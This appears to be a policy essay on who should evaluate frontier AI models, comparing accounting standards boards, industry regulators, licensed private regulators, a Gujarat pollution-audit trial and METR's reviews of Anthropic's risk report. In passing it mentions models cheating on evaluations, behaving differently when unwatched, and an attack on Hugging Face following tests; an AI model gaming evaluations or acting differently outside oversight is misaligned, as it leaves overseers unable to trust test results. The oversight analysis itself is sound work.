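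**A standards board could set the thresholds instead of the companies, as in accounting.** An expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules for American companies under the oversight of a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gallagher recommends this model for AI. The board could set the hospital trigger at 10 for everyone and revise the replicas each year without waiting for new legislation.

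The model has a weakness in testing, because companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until it collapsed in 2001, and in 2000 it earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that critics see the same conflict of interest in private AI evaluators and want governments to regulate instead.

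In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led industry body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees that authority, a private organisation that writes rules for brokerages, inspects them and can fine or expel them. CNN reported that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

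An AI body with all the powers of the financial one could do all three jobs. It would easily find expertise, since its members would employ most of the experts. But the largest members could dominate it and choose thresholds that suited them, whether lax ones for their own next models or strict ones for open-weight rivals. Much would depend on whether the government could overrule the body.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would have the government define the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Competition among these regulators could produce better tests than a single slow agency would, but a developer that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one.

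The government is supposed to prevent this by checking whether each regulator achieves the required outcomes. That works for frequent harms such as fraud, but works badly for catastrophes because a lax regulator can have a clean record for years. Suppose the government will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and one regulator's clients together run a risk of 1 in 1,000. There is still a 99% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods as well as its results, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to others.

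In September, Elon Musk called for the leading American and Chinese developers to evaluate one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill, computing power and motive to find faults, but they also have reason to exaggerate them, or to go easy on a competitor that will soon test their own model.

### What pollution audits in Gujarat showed

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factory pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution, but each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

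The trial covered 473 plants, and about half of them kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator made four changes:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, they tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

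Under the usual arrangement, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. At least 52 of every 59 violators were therefore reported as compliant. Even if every plant reported as over the limit really was, a plant reported as compliant still had about a 56% chance of being over it, compared with 59% for all plants.

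The four changes together made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If the improvement was the same for particulates alone, the chance that a plant with a clean report was over the limit would have fallen to about 20%. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. This suggests that the usual system failed because of its incentives, not because it attracted unusually dishonest auditors.

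The trial could not fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, and knowing that an engineer might repeat the measurement. A government that adopted only one of these changes should not expect the full 80%.

The conflict of interest carries over to AI. Anthropic has chosen Accenture, a consulting firm, as one of its evaluators and will pay it, much as a Gujarat factory paid its auditor. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. The company also writes that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

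Other parts of the trial apply less well to AI. Gujarat's auditors compared their readings with a legal limit, while AI evaluators mostly have only the company's own threshold. Honest audits would have done little to reduce pollution if the factories had set the limit themselves.

Repeating a test of an AI model would expose careless or dishonest evaluators only if both teams had to follow the same method. Otherwise, even two honest teams can get very different results, depending on how hard they try to draw out the model's ability and how they score cheating by the model. By contrast, an engineer who repeats a measurement of a chimney's emissions can expect a similar number.

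The small number of AI companies and evaluators also matters. Results bunched just inside a limit are visible when auditors produce hundreds of readings. Grok 4.1 Thinking's narrow pass on xAI's honesty test looks similar, but one score can't establish a pattern. A regulator can also choose at random from many pollution auditors, but only a few organisations can examine a leading AI model in depth. If there were four, random assignment would still stop a company from choosing its favourite, but each evaluator would eventually learn the secrets of most of the industry.

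### What outsiders get to see

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But METR depends on companies for access to their models and free use of them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because this access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing windows and tight limits on use to the same dependence.

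An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may soften its findings unprompted, and the company may also ask it to. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The terms of METR's work on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 varied widely.

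| METR's work | What METR could examine | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the report's section on misaligned AI, 20 October | Only Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Review of the section on automated research, 5 November | The internal report and extensive other private data | Could redact private information |
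| Embedded team of six, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |

A veto can mislead the public even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose four of ten reviews are critical and the company blocks three of those four. Readers then see seven reviews, only one of them critical, and conclude that outsiders are mostly satisfied. Anthropic did not veto the October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change while it reviewed their work. They also call that work "relatively lightweight". According to Mowshowitz's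 summary, METR questioned the report's method but affirmed that the risk was low.

These two judgements are compatible, just as an engineer can find a mistake in a bridge's calculations and still believe the bridge will stand. But if METR had other grounds for thinking the risk was low, its agreement is weak evidence that Anthropic's method would detect a high risk.

The November review was more troubling for Anthropic's thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL reports that METR also concluded that the public version of the report "overall understates" how much the company's progress was accelerating. An auditor with only the public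 report would have struggled to discover this.

Even so, access did not settle whether the company had crossed a threshold. In a companion study, METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post by Mowshowitz, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold for automated research in early 2026 also described a doubling, though against an earlier period. Because the range extends well below and well above two, the estimate cannot show whether the company has reached such a threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but she presented this as her own reading.

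Outsiders can't easily check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this drawback in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The safety argument is reasonable, since a report that helped every company accelerate would add to the danger METR was measuring. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which reason applied to a given passage, though an official with the right to see both the redacted and unredacted versions could.

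METR's finding also didn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. The company's six-week postponement of training, announced less than four weeks later, was voluntary. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of that report but had not done so.

There are also few people to do this work. METR now has roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect how the public sees two leading developers at once. Governments compete with the companies for the same experts. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, one of its advisers, had moved to OpenAI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over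 five years, which should train more people, though many of them will owe their careers to the industry they evaluate.

### Robinson's case for a safety culture

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases before he resigned. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture.

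OpenAI releases a system, finds problems and then strengthens its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argues that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thinks developers need new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and that they need it before they build much more capable systems.

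According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it is working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Joshua Achiam called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct", which is stronger support than praise from the company's usual critics because he still works at OpenAI.

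The events before the attack on Hugging Face illustrate Robinson's point. OpenAI's staff resumed their tests after two warnings, and no capability trigger required them to stop. A company could add a rule for that situation, but the next warning would probably be one the rule didn't mention. In an airport or a nuclear plant, people are supposed to stop when something looks wrong, even if no rule covers it.

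Mowshowitz goes further than Robinson and argues that people determined to game a rule will always find a way. He may be right, but some rules still work better than others. The Gujarat auditors had been gaming theirs for years, and changing who hired, paid and checked them greatly reduced false reports within two years, even though the auditors were the same.

Culture is also a poor substitute for rules because outsiders can't measure it well and a new chief executive can change it. Aviation and nuclear power developed their habits of caution under pressure from regulators, who can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor. That power makes it expensive for managers to ignore a worried engineer. Robinson agrees that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the companies. Embedded evaluators could help here by asking engineers in private whether anyone listened the last time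 they raised an alarm, which a published test score can't show.
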